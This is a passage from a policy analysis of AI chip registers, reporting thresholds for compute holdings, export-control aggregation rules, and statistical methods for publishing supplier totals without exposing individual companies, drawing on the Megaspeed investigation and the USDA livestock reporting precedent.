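Reconciliation works less well for chips that a company makes for itself and never sells. When Google installs its own TPUs, it is both designer and buyer, and both of its reports probably come from the same internal database, so officials learn very little if the two agree. Broadcom's deliveries and the packagers' counts would still be outside evidence of how many TPUs exist, but once the chips reach Google, the only check on its figures would be to inspect its data centres.

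Even that evidence is missing for chips made outside the system, such as Huawei's Ascends, so the register would need to list them separately, with an estimated range that reflects the uncertainty about their number. If any reached a participating country, the importer could open a record for them at customs. Scher and colleagues would make China a founding member of their treaty, which would solve the problem if China agreed. Shavit would monitor sales of lithography machines, which could reveal that a new factory existed but not how many chips it had made.

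Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on inspecting specific facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme around 1990. The agency then began to use much broader information about each country. The managers of a chip register would have to do something similar and keep using satellite images, customs data and tips from insiders even when the reports were fully consistent.

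Resale is hard to track because the few large distributors that handle Nvidia's chips supply many small resellers around the world. US export law still applies to the chips after they are sold abroad, so a foreign reseller can break it, but BIS can't easily read that reseller's books without help from the reseller's government. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knew about the diversion. However, BIS treats warning signs as a reason for a seller to ask questions, and a seller can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the answers. Officials would most want a record of these resales, because diversion is least likely at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies.

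Electricity use can help to check a site, as Malaysia's plan would allow, but it can't confirm a chip count, because different mixes of chips can draw the same power and chips in storage draw none. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as somewhat useful to domestic authorities for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and don't rely on it for smaller ones. A data centre could also be hidden in a plant that would be expected to use a lot of power, and the treaty's drafters suggest that governments might have to inspect every aluminium smelter to check that none had been converted.

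### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case in which officials have had to trace chips through sales records involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and denies diverting any to China. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives an official chronology. The department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, dated 16 November 2026, refers only to criminal conduct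 that "may have occurred".

Officials requested Nvidia's records at least four months after the investigation started. With a register, they could have looked up all of Megaspeed's chips on the first day. They also had to ask about indirect sales, and Nvidia may not know about all of them, since a server maker or distributor can resell its chips. A register in which each buyer confirmed its purchases would not depend on how much Nvidia knew.

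Sales records can show who bought the chips, but not where the chips are a year later, and checking on them has still required a visit. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors need a list of what should be there to confirm that the right chips are present. BIS's records mostly show cumulative shipments, and its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with a special pre-approved status, so it already has a form it could extend to others.

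Even a perfect register of owners, operators and sites would not show who was renting the chips. A company could keep every chip at its registered address and rent all of them to a customer that US rules didn't allow, and its record would still be correct. Officials would have to get the customer's name from the company.

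## Where should reporting thresholds be set?

A threshold determines who has to report, and therefore how much compute goes uncounted. It can apply to a chip, a cluster, a company or a transaction, and this choice matters as much as the number. For example, if a company buys 2,000 H100s in twenty orders of 100 and puts half of them in each of two unconnected buildings, the count is 2,000 for the company, 1,000 for each cluster and 100 for each transaction.

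| Threshold applies to | Example | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip | Any chip above 10,000 TPP | Yes, all 2,000 |
| A cluster | More than 1,500 linked chips | No, each building has 1,000 |
| A company | More than 1,500 chips in total | Yes |
| A transaction | More than 500 chips in one order | No, each order is for 100 |

A chip threshold determines which products count, so the other thresholds usually have to be combined with one. BIS (2026) sets one in its rule on exports to China, at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. AMD's MI325X falls only 0.4% below that limit, with a TPP of 20,919 according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS probably chose the limit with particular products in mind, and a company could design a new chip to fall just below it. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their draft treaty by adding up the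 computing power of all the chips in a cluster, because they see no clear line between AI chips and others.

Transaction thresholds work better when they apply to a customer's total over a period. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. A buyer couldn't have avoided that limit by splitting a large order into smaller ones within the year.

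### From 16 chips to 680,000

The thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

| Proposal | Threshold as written | H100-equivalents | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s | 16 | Chips in one place or on a fast network |
| US rule (November 2026) | More than 12 million TPP | 758 | Compute for Chinese and certain other companies, across linked sites |
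| Withdrawn US draft (March 2026), lower tier | 1,000 GB300s | About 3,400 | Chips in a shipment |
| US proposal (2024) | More than 10^20 operations per second | About 50,500 or 101,000 | Machines on a very fast network |
| Withdrawn US draft (March 2026), upper tier | 200,000 GB300s | About 680,000 | One organisation's chips in one country |

The first figure for the 2024 proposal assumes 8-bit numbers, and the second assumes 16-bit numbers. The GB300 figures use the National Law Review's estimate of 54,000 TPP per chip, or 3.4 H100s, which is based on the chip's speed with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, and the two tiers would be about 2,500 and 500,000 H100s.

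MIRI chose a threshold of 16 H100s to prevent secret training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, busy half the time, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring training, and two years to reach 10^24, its threshold for banning it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The researchers think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their estimates imply that a threshold of 16 would be hard to enforce, but they suggest that the treaty's technical body might have to lower it to eight.

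BIS (2026) wants the November 2026 rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't buy. It set the threshold to mark where it wants to intervene, not to produce a count.

The withdrawn draft would also have controlled exports. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have been approved quickly. For medium-sized installations, exporters would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and customers would have had to disclose how they used the hardware and accept US inspections. An organisation with 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate with Washington and give security assurances, and it would have had to invest in US AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February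 and withdrew it in March without explanation. A US official told Reuters it had never got past an early stage. Its tiers are still a useful model for reporting, because small owners could file a short form and only the largest would have to give details.

BIS intended its 2024 proposal to cover clusters that could train the most advanced models. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre that September had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If BIS was counting 16-bit operations, its threshold was slightly higher than that and might have covered no one. If it was counting 8-bit operations, the threshold could have covered that site and a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, provided each worked as one linked cluster. This may partly explain why BIS could say only that between zero and 15 companies would have to report.

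### How much compute would each level miss?

A lower threshold covers more compute but requires many more organizations to report, most of them small. No public dataset lists every cluster, so estimating this trade-off involves some guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents, those sites average roughly 205,000 each. The International Energy Agency is tracking 93 large AI sites that companies are building or expanding, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A threshold of around 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore probably cover about a hundred sites and miss half of all compute.

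The top row of the next table roughly follows those figures. The other rows are invented to show how the trade-off might look below that level.

| Cluster threshold (H100-equivalents) | Clusters to report | Share of compute missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 100 | 12,500 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 37,500 | Almost none |

In this example, lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 100 would add 10,000 clusters but only 7.5% of the world's compute. The burden would depend heavily on what the form asked for. If reporting took 333 hours a year for each of the 37,500 clusters in the last row, the time per company implied by BIS's estimate for the 2024 proposal, it would occupy more than 6,000 people full time. A form that asked only for chip models, quantities and locations might take ten hours a year per cluster, which would occupy fewer than 200 people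 full time.

Missing 10% would be acceptable for an estimate of the world total, especially if suppliers reported as well. If suppliers had shipped 40 million H100-equivalents and the larger clusters held 36 million, officials would know that the other four million were in small clusters, in storage, out of service or hidden. But four million is two and a half times the highest estimate of what smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That is a good reason to set a very low threshold in a treaty to stop AI development, but a weak reason to set one in a system meant to measure supply.

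For suppliers, there is hardly any trade-off between coverage and the number of reports. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei, the smallest of the five, shipped roughly 135,000, so a threshold of 100,000 a quarter would have covered them all. The designers that Epoch AI leaves out of its sales database probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock, so five reports would cover more than 90% of output. A sixth, from Microsoft or Meta, would add a little more. In the invented example, covering as much would take reports on about 2,500 clusters.

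A US law might not reach Huawei, but the other four would still cover about 87% if they also reported the chips they install in their own data centres. Designers below the threshold could file a single annual total, so officials would know when a designer was about to cross it. But with only five or six companies on the list, it is harder to publish a total without revealing one company's figures.

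### What if owners split their chips up?

An owner can avoid a fixed threshold by splitting its holdings. Suppose a Chinese company sets up four subsidiaries in Singapore, and each rents 750 H100s from a different data centre. Each subsidiary uses 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit in the November rule, but together they use 47.5 million.

Aggregation rules determine which holdings are added together. Under the November rule, a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. According to Katten, the rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for Chinese companies. But it adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole,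 including over digital links. If the four data centres in the example have no such links, the group may stay under the limit at each one.

It's also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Katten describes the limit as the compute that a data centre provides to "a" restricted company, but the National Law Review quotes wording that refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s at one site, they would use 15.8 million TPP between them. The supplier would need a licence if the limit applies to their combined use, but not if it applies to each company separately. BIS could settle this in the final rule.

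BIS says an older control applies wherever a restricted company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of the capacity. This test has no minimum size, so a company couldn't avoid it by spreading chips over many small sites, but could by renting a small part of a large one. A Chinese company that rented 700 of the 10,000 H100s in a data centre would have 7% of the capacity and 11.1 million TPP, and would fall below both thresholds.

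Scher and colleagues define a cluster more broadly than the 2024 proposal, which would have counted only machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. In their definition, chips count together if they are in the same place, if the machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. The treaty would also forbid owners from splitting up clusters to escape registration, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Its memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is another safeguard, because memory helps with training spread over several sites. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed this limit even though they have only the processing power of ten H100s.

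If the aim is to count chips, a simpler rule would work. Each corporate group would add up all its chips, linked or not, and list every site if the total passed the threshold. Owners could not avoid reporting by disconnecting chips or moving them to a subsidiary. The rule would need a convention for joint ventures, such as counting all the chips under the company that operates them.

### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

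Hardware improves and buyers keep adding more of it, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller users. The number of years before a user reaches the threshold is log(threshold ÷ current holdings) ÷ log(yearly growth factor). If a user holds a tenth of the threshold today and its holdings grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, Epoch AI's latest growth rate for quarterly additions of compute, it will reach the threshold in log 10 ÷ log 2.5, or about two and a half years.

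That is probably too fast for an ordinary user, because much of the market's growth comes from big companies spending more. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. A laboratory that replaces its hardware on an unchanged budget would increase its computing power at about that rate.

| Present holding | If it grows with the market | On an unchanged budget |
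|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 9 months | 21 months |
| A tenth | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| A hundredth | 5 years | 11.5 years |

The owner in the middle row, at the 12 million TPP threshold, has about 76 H100s and might be a university. The owner in the top row, at MIRI's threshold, has a single server with eight H100s. The performance of 16 H100s cost $500,000 in 2025 and would cost about $68,000 by 2030. MIRI's threshold has already begun to age, since a single new server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has the TPP of about 27 H100s, which is enough to cross it.

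Growth could also be faster. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, the owner with a tenth of the threshold would reach it in less than two years.

A threshold in operations per second can also become too lenient, because it ignores improvements in memory and networking. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by Epoch AI's model, a GB300 can do eight times as much work as an H200 when running AI agents. Three racks of GB300s, or 216 chips, stay just under 12 million TPP. At that ratio, they could do the work of 1,728 H200s, although only 757 H200s fit under the same limit. The real advantage may be much smaller, since a test with the Kimi K3 model got only about half the throughput Epoch AI's model predicted for the GB300.

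### How could a threshold keep up?

Governments could revise the threshold periodically, but they are slow to change rules. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that it formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, quarterly additions of compute would increase almost fourfold in those 18 months. Revision would work better if the law set a formula and the agency only had to publish a new number every January. Even then, the market would grow by a factor of 2.5 between updates.

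A threshold tied to the largest clusters would keep reporting focused on the companies most likely to train the most advanced models. If it were set at a tenth of the largest site's capacity, it would have been 10,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, 20,000 in February 2025 and 30,000 in June 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. The first increase would have come entirely from the expansion of one data centre, Colossus 1, and could have exempted other owners whose capacity had not changed. The capacity of the largest site has also been doubling every seven months, faster than additions to the world's capacity. If this continued, the threshold would probably miss a growing share of compute.

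For suppliers, it would be better to set the threshold as a share of the market. A rule could cover every designer that accounted for more than 1% of the computing power shipped in the previous year. At the rate of late 2025, that would be about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. The threshold would rise with the market, and coverage would stay high unless production spread to many small companies. A designer can't calculate its own share if the total is secret, so the agency would have to convert the percentage into an amount of computing power and announce it. In the first year, Epoch AI's estimates would be accurate enough to calculate that amount.

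A threshold of 1% of the world stock would be much too high for owners. With a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, it would exempt anyone with fewer than 400,000, including most of the companies that officials have had trouble tracing. About 1,000 H100-equivalents for each corporate group would be a sensible starting threshold, with a short reporting form and a yearly adjustment. The adjustment could follow the 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar. An owner below the threshold would then stay below it if its budget didn't change, but would eventually cross it if it kept spending more.

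Raising a threshold every year would be wrong if its purpose were to catch dangerous training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three to give the same protection. No register could track amounts that small, so their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

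## Can totals be published without exposing individual suppliers?

When only five or six companies report, each can subtract its own figure from a published total and learn something about the others. Statistical agencies have long had this problem with mining, meatpacking and other industries with few producers, and they use arithmetic tests to decide whether a total is safe to publish.

### Three tests for a safe total

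The minimum-respondent rule sets the smallest number of companies that a total can cover, usually three. A total for one company is that company's figure. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. If there are three, subtraction leaves only the sum of the other two. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 forbids statisticians from revealing how many companies contributed to a figure if there were fewer than five, according to the UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026).

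An agency has to count corporate groups here, because five subsidiaries of one cloud company could otherwise pass as five respondents.

The dominance rule covers markets that have enough companies but where one or two are very large. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which compiles the country's mineral statistics, withholds a total if one company contributes more than 75% of it or two companies contribute more than 90%, according to its leaflet *Proprietary Data*. If one company has nearly all of a market, the published total is a good estimate of that company's output.

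The p% rule tests how closely a rival could estimate the largest company's figure. A total is unsafe if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where T is the total, x₁ is the largest company's contribution and x₂ is the second largest's. Agencies typically set p between 5 and 25.

The formula is based on the second-largest company because that company can best estimate the largest company's figure. It can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves the largest company's figure plus those of all the smaller companies. The rule assumes that its estimate of the smaller companies' combined output could be off by as much as 100% of that output. If this possible error is less than p% of the largest company's figure, the estimate of the largest company's figure is too accurate. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter in a handbook for US agencies, explains that if the largest company is safe on these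 assumptions, all the others are too.

Here is the rule applied to two invented markets, with p at 10:

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' output | 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 92, 7, 1 |
| Total minus the two largest | 20 | 1 |
| 10% of the largest | 6 | 9.2 |
| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

In market B, the second company can subtract its own 7 from the total of 100 to find that the other two produced 93 together. Even if it knows only that the third company produced between 0 and 2, it can tell that the largest produced between 91 and 93. The minimum-respondent rule alone would have allowed this total to be published, because there are three companies.

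In market A, the same calculation puts the largest company's figure anywhere between 40 and 80. But if the second, third and fourth companies shared their figures with each other, the only figure they wouldn't know besides the largest company's would be the smallest company's 4. That is less than 6, so the total would be unsafe to publish.

### Would a total for AI chips pass?

In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei about 583,000 together. Whether an agency could have published the total depends on which test it used:

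| Test | AI chips, late 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least three companies | 5 | Pass |
| No company with 60% or more | 65.5% | Fail |
| No company above 75%, no two above 90% | 65.5% and 87% | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 10 | 583,000 against 296,000 | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 20 | 583,000 against 592,000 | Fail |

A US law might not apply to Huawei, so an official total might cover only the other four suppliers. Nvidia and Google would then account for almost exactly 90% of it. One good quarter for either could push their combined share over the USGS limit, and the public would lose the figure just as supply was changing.

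A stricter version, the pq rule, accounts for what rivals already know. Suppose Google could estimate the three smaller companies' combined output to within 50%, about the usual margin in Epoch AI's estimates, instead of 100%. The possible error in its estimate of Nvidia's output would then fall from 583,000 to about 292,000. That is just under 10% of Nvidia's output, so the total would narrowly fail the rule even with p at 10.

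This result is a little odd, because outsiders can already estimate Nvidia's worldwide output almost that closely, so Google would learn very little from the total. Nvidia has more to lose from figures on particular products, countries or customers. Total output is more sensitive for Amazon and Google, because outsiders' estimates of it are much worse.

More detailed totals would often fail disclosure tests. A figure for GPUs alone would cover little besides Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so each company could subtract its own figure to work out the other's. A figure for wafers from foundries would mostly be TSMC's. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, so a total for memory would only just meet the usual minimum number of suppliers and might still fail the other tests.

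### What if the largest company publishes its own sales?

Suppose an agency has published the total of 100 for market A, and the largest company then announces that it sold 60. Everyone then knows that the other four sold 40 in total. That figure still passes the p% rule, because the two largest of the four sold 20 and 10, and the remaining 10 is well above 10% of 20. If the second company also announces its sales, the other three are still safe. But if the third does too, the last two companies can work out each other's figures exactly.

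In market B, a single announcement can expose another company's sales. If the largest company announces that it sold 92, the second company can subtract that and its own 7 from the total of 100 to learn that the third sold 1. In market A, two companies can announce their sales without exposing another company's only because there are more companies.

Something similar could easily happen with AI chips, since Nvidia has already volunteered one count of its shipments. Suppose the agency published a quarterly total for four US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon), and Nvidia and Google each announced their own output for that quarter in H100-equivalents. AMD and Amazon could then calculate each other's output, even though neither had published its own figure.

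An agency can't stop companies from announcing their sales, so it would have to check recent announcements before each release. It couldn't withdraw a total that was already public, so to be safe, it could test each total as if Nvidia's figure were known.

### Why does withholding one figure force others out?

Withholding an unsafe figure is called suppression. On its own it often achieves nothing, because readers can recover the figure by subtraction. Suppose an agency has these figures for chips shipped in a quarter, in thousands, and only one company ships custom chips to Asia:

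| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 500 | 120 | 80 | 700 |
| Custom chips | 200 | 30 | 20 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 150 | 100 | 950 |

If the agency withholds only the 20, readers can subtract 200 and 30 from the row total of 250 and get it back. So the agency also withholds the 30 for Europe. Readers can still go down the Asia column and subtract 80 from 100, so the 80 has to go as well. The 120 has to go too, or readers could use it to recover the 80. This is what the agency can publish:

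| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 500 | Withheld | Withheld | 700 |
| Custom chips | 200 | Withheld | Withheld | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 150 | 100 | 950 |

Readers now know only that the company shipped between 0 and 50,000 custom chips to Asia. The agency has withheld figures that cover 250,000 chips to hide a figure of 20,000. The Government Analysis Function confirms that protecting one unsafe figure can take up to three of these secondary suppressions. In this case the agency would do better to merge Europe and Asia into one column, which would hide the same figure without leaving gaps in the table.

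Agencies use software to choose which additional figures to withhold in large sets of tables. They also have to withhold the same information where it appears in another form. For example, if an agency withheld the number of H200s but published the number of memory stacks that went into them, readers could calculate the number of chips by dividing by six, because each H200 has six stacks.

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), the US handbook, recommends keeping the value of p secret. Suppose readers can work out from the rest of a table that a hidden figure is between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency aimed for a margin of exactly 20% on each side, they can deduce that the figure is 100. An online toolkit has since replaced the handbook, but current British guidance also recommends secrecy. USGS and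 the US Department of Agriculture nevertheless publish their limits.

### How livestock reporting got past its own secrecy rule

The Department of Agriculture's livestock programme is a useful precedent because it compels large companies in a concentrated industry to report, and publishes the results within hours. Before 2001, meatpackers reported their purchases voluntarily. The industry was becoming more concentrated, and packers were buying more animals under private contracts instead of in open cash sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act* (2019), the department estimated in 2000 that voluntary reports missed 35% to 40% of cattle transactions, 40% of lamb transactions and 75% of hog transactions. Farmers complained that they couldn't tell what a fair price was.

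Some packers objected that compulsory reporting would be expensive and could expose confidential business information. Others came to support a national law, partly because several states were starting to pass their own. Congress passed the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act in October 1999, and reporting began on 2 April 2001.

The law applies to plants that slaughter at least 125,000 cattle or 100,000 hogs a year, with a lower threshold for lambs. Packers report prices, quantities and types of contract. For most cattle they do this twice a day, by 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The department's Agricultural Marketing Service publishes the combined results about an hour after receiving the reports.

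At first the service used a common federal guideline known as 3/60. At least three companies had to contribute to each figure, and no company could account for 60% or more of the volume. The service applied both tests to every figure in every report. A report might cover only a few hours of trading, so a figure often failed because one or two packers hadn't bought anything that morning.

Between 2 April and 14 June 2001, the Agricultural Marketing Service withheld 703 of its 2,376 scheduled daily reports on cattle and swine, or about 30%, according to its *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001). Many of the others were published with lines or whole sections missing. The Congressional Research Service puts the share of daily reports withheld over almost the same period at 24%, perhaps because it also counted other kinds of report.

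The service replaced the guideline on 20 August 2001. The new one, called 3/70/20, has three conditions, all measured over the most recent 60 days:

- At least three companies must have provided data at least half of the time.
- No company may have provided more than 70% of the data.
- No company may have been the only one reporting more than 20% of the time.

The service calculated that this guideline would have blocked fewer than 2% of the reports scheduled that spring. Raising the limit from 60% to 70% helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from testing two months of data together instead of testing each report separately.

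As a result, the service can publish a report that contains a single company's data, which the old guideline did not allow. It considers this safe for two reasons. It doesn't disclose how many companies contributed or which ones, so a reader of the morning's cattle prices can't tell whether they come from four packers or one. Its data also showed that the pattern of who reported was mostly random.

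An AI chip agency could copy the longer testing period but would gain less from it. Nvidia sells chips all the time, so everyone would know that its figures were in every report. A 60-day test would cover only two monthly reports. Nvidia's 65.5% share would meet the 70% condition, but a rise of five percentage points would put it over the limit.

The service still can't publish everything. In 2017 it couldn't report contract purchases of lambs separately because so few companies buy large numbers of them, and that December it stopped publishing its national weekly lamb report. Contracts had accounted for about 60% of lamb purchases in 2016. At the industry's request, the service commissioned a study of whether it could relax the guideline for lambs. The study concluded that it couldn't, and suggested combining contract and cash purchases in one report. The service now publishes that combined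 report, so farmers can see an average price for all lambs but not whether contracts pay better than cash.

Compliance has been good but imperfect. In the 2018 fiscal year the service audited 457 plants and 4,389 lots of animals or meat, and found 369 violations. It classed 270 of them as major, meaning that a packer had failed to report or had made an error serious enough to make the published figures less accurate. The service can fine a packer $10,000 for each violation it doesn't correct. The programme costs the service about $4 million a year.

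The reporting requirement lapsed in September 2005, and Congress took a year to renew it. About 90% of packers kept reporting voluntarily, which was enough for the department to publish most of its reports. The packers had already paid for their reporting systems and may have expected the law to return. Their continued reporting is mildly encouraging for a chip survey that relied on the Defense Production Act, which has also lapsed repeatedly.

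Most of the evidence on the programme's value is about how much people use it. The Congressional Research Service says the programme has made the market more transparent for everyone and that the industry has generally supported renewing it. A study the department commissioned found that the industry had no benchmark for judging prices when a government shutdown interrupted the reports in 2013. A separate study in 2009 concluded that compulsory reports on wholesale pork would be beneficial, and Congress added them to the programme the following year.

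Neither finding shows that farmers received better prices. The reports also didn't bring back the open market. Cash sales fell from almost 50% of cattle purchases in January 2002 to about 25% in May 2019, and from 17% of hog purchases to less than 2%. Packers still have to report the contract purchases that replaced them, so the department hasn't lost track of the market as it did in the 1990s. But cash prices now come from a small number of sales, which worries both farmers and packers.

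### The letter W

When a mineral has too few producers, USGS prints a "W", for "withheld", in place of the figure. For example, *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) describes one commercial-scale lithium operation in the United States, in Nevada. The report's table has a W for US production in every year from 2021 to 2025.

USGS also withholds US consumption, because it calculates that figure from production, imports, exports and changes in stocks. If it published consumption, anyone could work out production. USGS also leaves the United States out of its world total of about 290,000 tonnes for 2025.

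USGS does give a rough figure for dependence on imports, which was more than 50% of consumption in 2025. Readers can use this to put an upper limit on US production. The United States imported about 3,800 tonnes and exported about 2,000, for net imports of 1,800. If that was more than half of consumption, then consumption was below 3,600 tonnes and production was below 1,800, leaving aside changes in stocks. Omitting US production therefore changes the world total by less than 1%. The omission matters much more to someone who wants to know how well the United States could manage without imports.

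USGS (2026) also reported that US lithium production had risen, without saying by how much. The direction of change and an upper limit may be enough for a public that mainly wants to know whether supply is growing.

The gaps do inconvenience other users. Third Way's *US Import Dependency and China's Share* charts US dependence on imported minerals, but it marks antimony, tungsten and several others as data that USGS withheld. The problem is worst for minerals with few domestic producers, which are often the ones policymakers worry about.

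Officials can still use figures that are withheld from the public. According to USGS, the National Security Council has often used USGS data to study whether the country would have enough materials in a mobilisation. An AI chip agency could likewise give complete figures to the officials handling an emergency and print a W, for "withheld", in the public table.

### What could an agency publish instead?

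A W is the bluntest option. The alternatives all give the public something, and each makes the figures less useful in a different way.

| Remedy | What the public might see | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wider categories | All AI chips shipped to South-East Asia | Separate figures for Malaysia and Thailand |
| Delay | The exact total, six months late | The newest chips |
| Ranges | "4 million to 5 million H100-equivalents" | Small changes |
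| An index | Shipments at 126, up from 100 | The number of chips |
| Company consent | Exact figures, possibly by company | Figures that a company would rather hide |
| Random noise | A total that could be up to 10% out | Most of the advantage over outsiders' estimates |
| Joint computation | The exact total | Any check on each company's figure |

**Wider categories** are the first thing to try. The Government Analysis Function recommends redesigning a table before withholding anything from it. The livestock service has widened its categories by grouping regions and publishing more national reports, as the Agricultural Marketing Service's *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline* explains. For chips, a combined total for GPUs and custom chips would be much safer than separate totals. But merging categories doesn't help if the same company dominates all of them.

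**Delaying publication** would still let Google calculate Nvidia's output by subtraction, but the result would be out of date and less useful for planning Google's own prices or orders. At 2025's rate of growth, however, a six-month-old count would leave out about 40% of the current stock of compute. A delay of a few weeks, until the companies had reported their quarterly results, would leave out much less and would avoid giving investors an early look at those results.

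**Ranges** can make even market B safe. Suppose the agency publishes "90 to 110" instead of 100. The second company subtracts its own 7, allows up to 2 for the third, and finds that the largest produced between 81 and 103, or within about 12% of the true 92. That satisfies a 10% rule. The agency has to fix the boundaries in advance, because if it centred each range on the true total, readers could find the total by taking the midpoint. Ranges suit AI chips unusually well because supply grows fast enough for the growth to show. At the latest rate from Epoch AI, quarterly shipments rise by about 26% from one quarter to the next, enough to move from a range of 4 to 5 million into the next one up.

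**An index** shows growth without revealing the amounts, so it is useful as a headline figure. But one leaked or well-estimated total would let readers convert every other number in the series to an amount. If they knew that 100 stood for 4.5 million H100-equivalents, they would know that 126 stood for about 5.7 million. In a market like B, the index would also follow the largest company's growth very closely.

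**Consent** is the only remedy that can give the public exact figures for named companies. USGS asks on its survey forms whether it may release a company's data. If fewer than three companies contribute to a figure, all of them must agree. Permission from the largest company alone may not be enough, since publishing its figure can expose the others. In market B, the third company would need protection even if the first agreed to publication. USGS can also use data that companies have already made public. It says its monthly molybdenum table draws on figures published by the mining company Freeport-McMoRan.

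Nvidia might well agree to publish a total, though the one it announced in late 2025 left out China, which export officials would have most wanted to see. Companies could also withdraw consent during an emergency, unless they had agreed in advance to a fixed period.

**Random noise** means changing each company's figure slightly before adding the figures up. In the US handbook's method, an agency might multiply one company's figures by about 1.1 and another's by about 0.9, choosing the direction at random. The errors mostly cancel when there are hundreds of companies, but not when Nvidia has two-thirds of the market. If the agency raised Nvidia's figure by 10%, that alone would raise the total by about 6.5%. The agency would also have to keep the same multiplier each quarter, because switching from 0.9 to 1.1 would look like 22% growth.

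**Joint computation** lets companies calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone, including the agency. One method starts with each company splitting its figure into random parts that add up to the true number. Suppose three companies have shipped 60, 30 and 10. Each keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | True figure |
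|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | −15 | 60 |
| B | 70 | −50 | 10 | 30 |
| C | −5 | 35 | −20 | 10 |
| Sum | 85 | 40 | −25 | 100 |

Each company announces only the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 100, the correct total, but no company has seen another's figure. In practice, the parts would be random numbers from a very large range, so no one could infer a company's figure from a single part.

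This could persuade a foreign memory maker to take part if it didn't want to give its production figures to the US government. But it doesn't make the total itself any safer, because the second company in market B could still subtract its 7 from a jointly computed 100. The companies could use the same kind of technique to check whether a total passed the p% rule before anyone saw it.

The bigger problem with joint computation is that the agency would have no individual figures to check. A company could enter 50 instead of 60, and nobody could compare its entry with reports from TSMC or the packaging firms. The system depends on such comparisons to catch errors, so it should not give them up, at least for the main designers. Those companies could report to the agency in the ordinary way, and the agency could use joint computation only for suppliers that would otherwise report nothing.

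### How well does the law protect what the agency holds?

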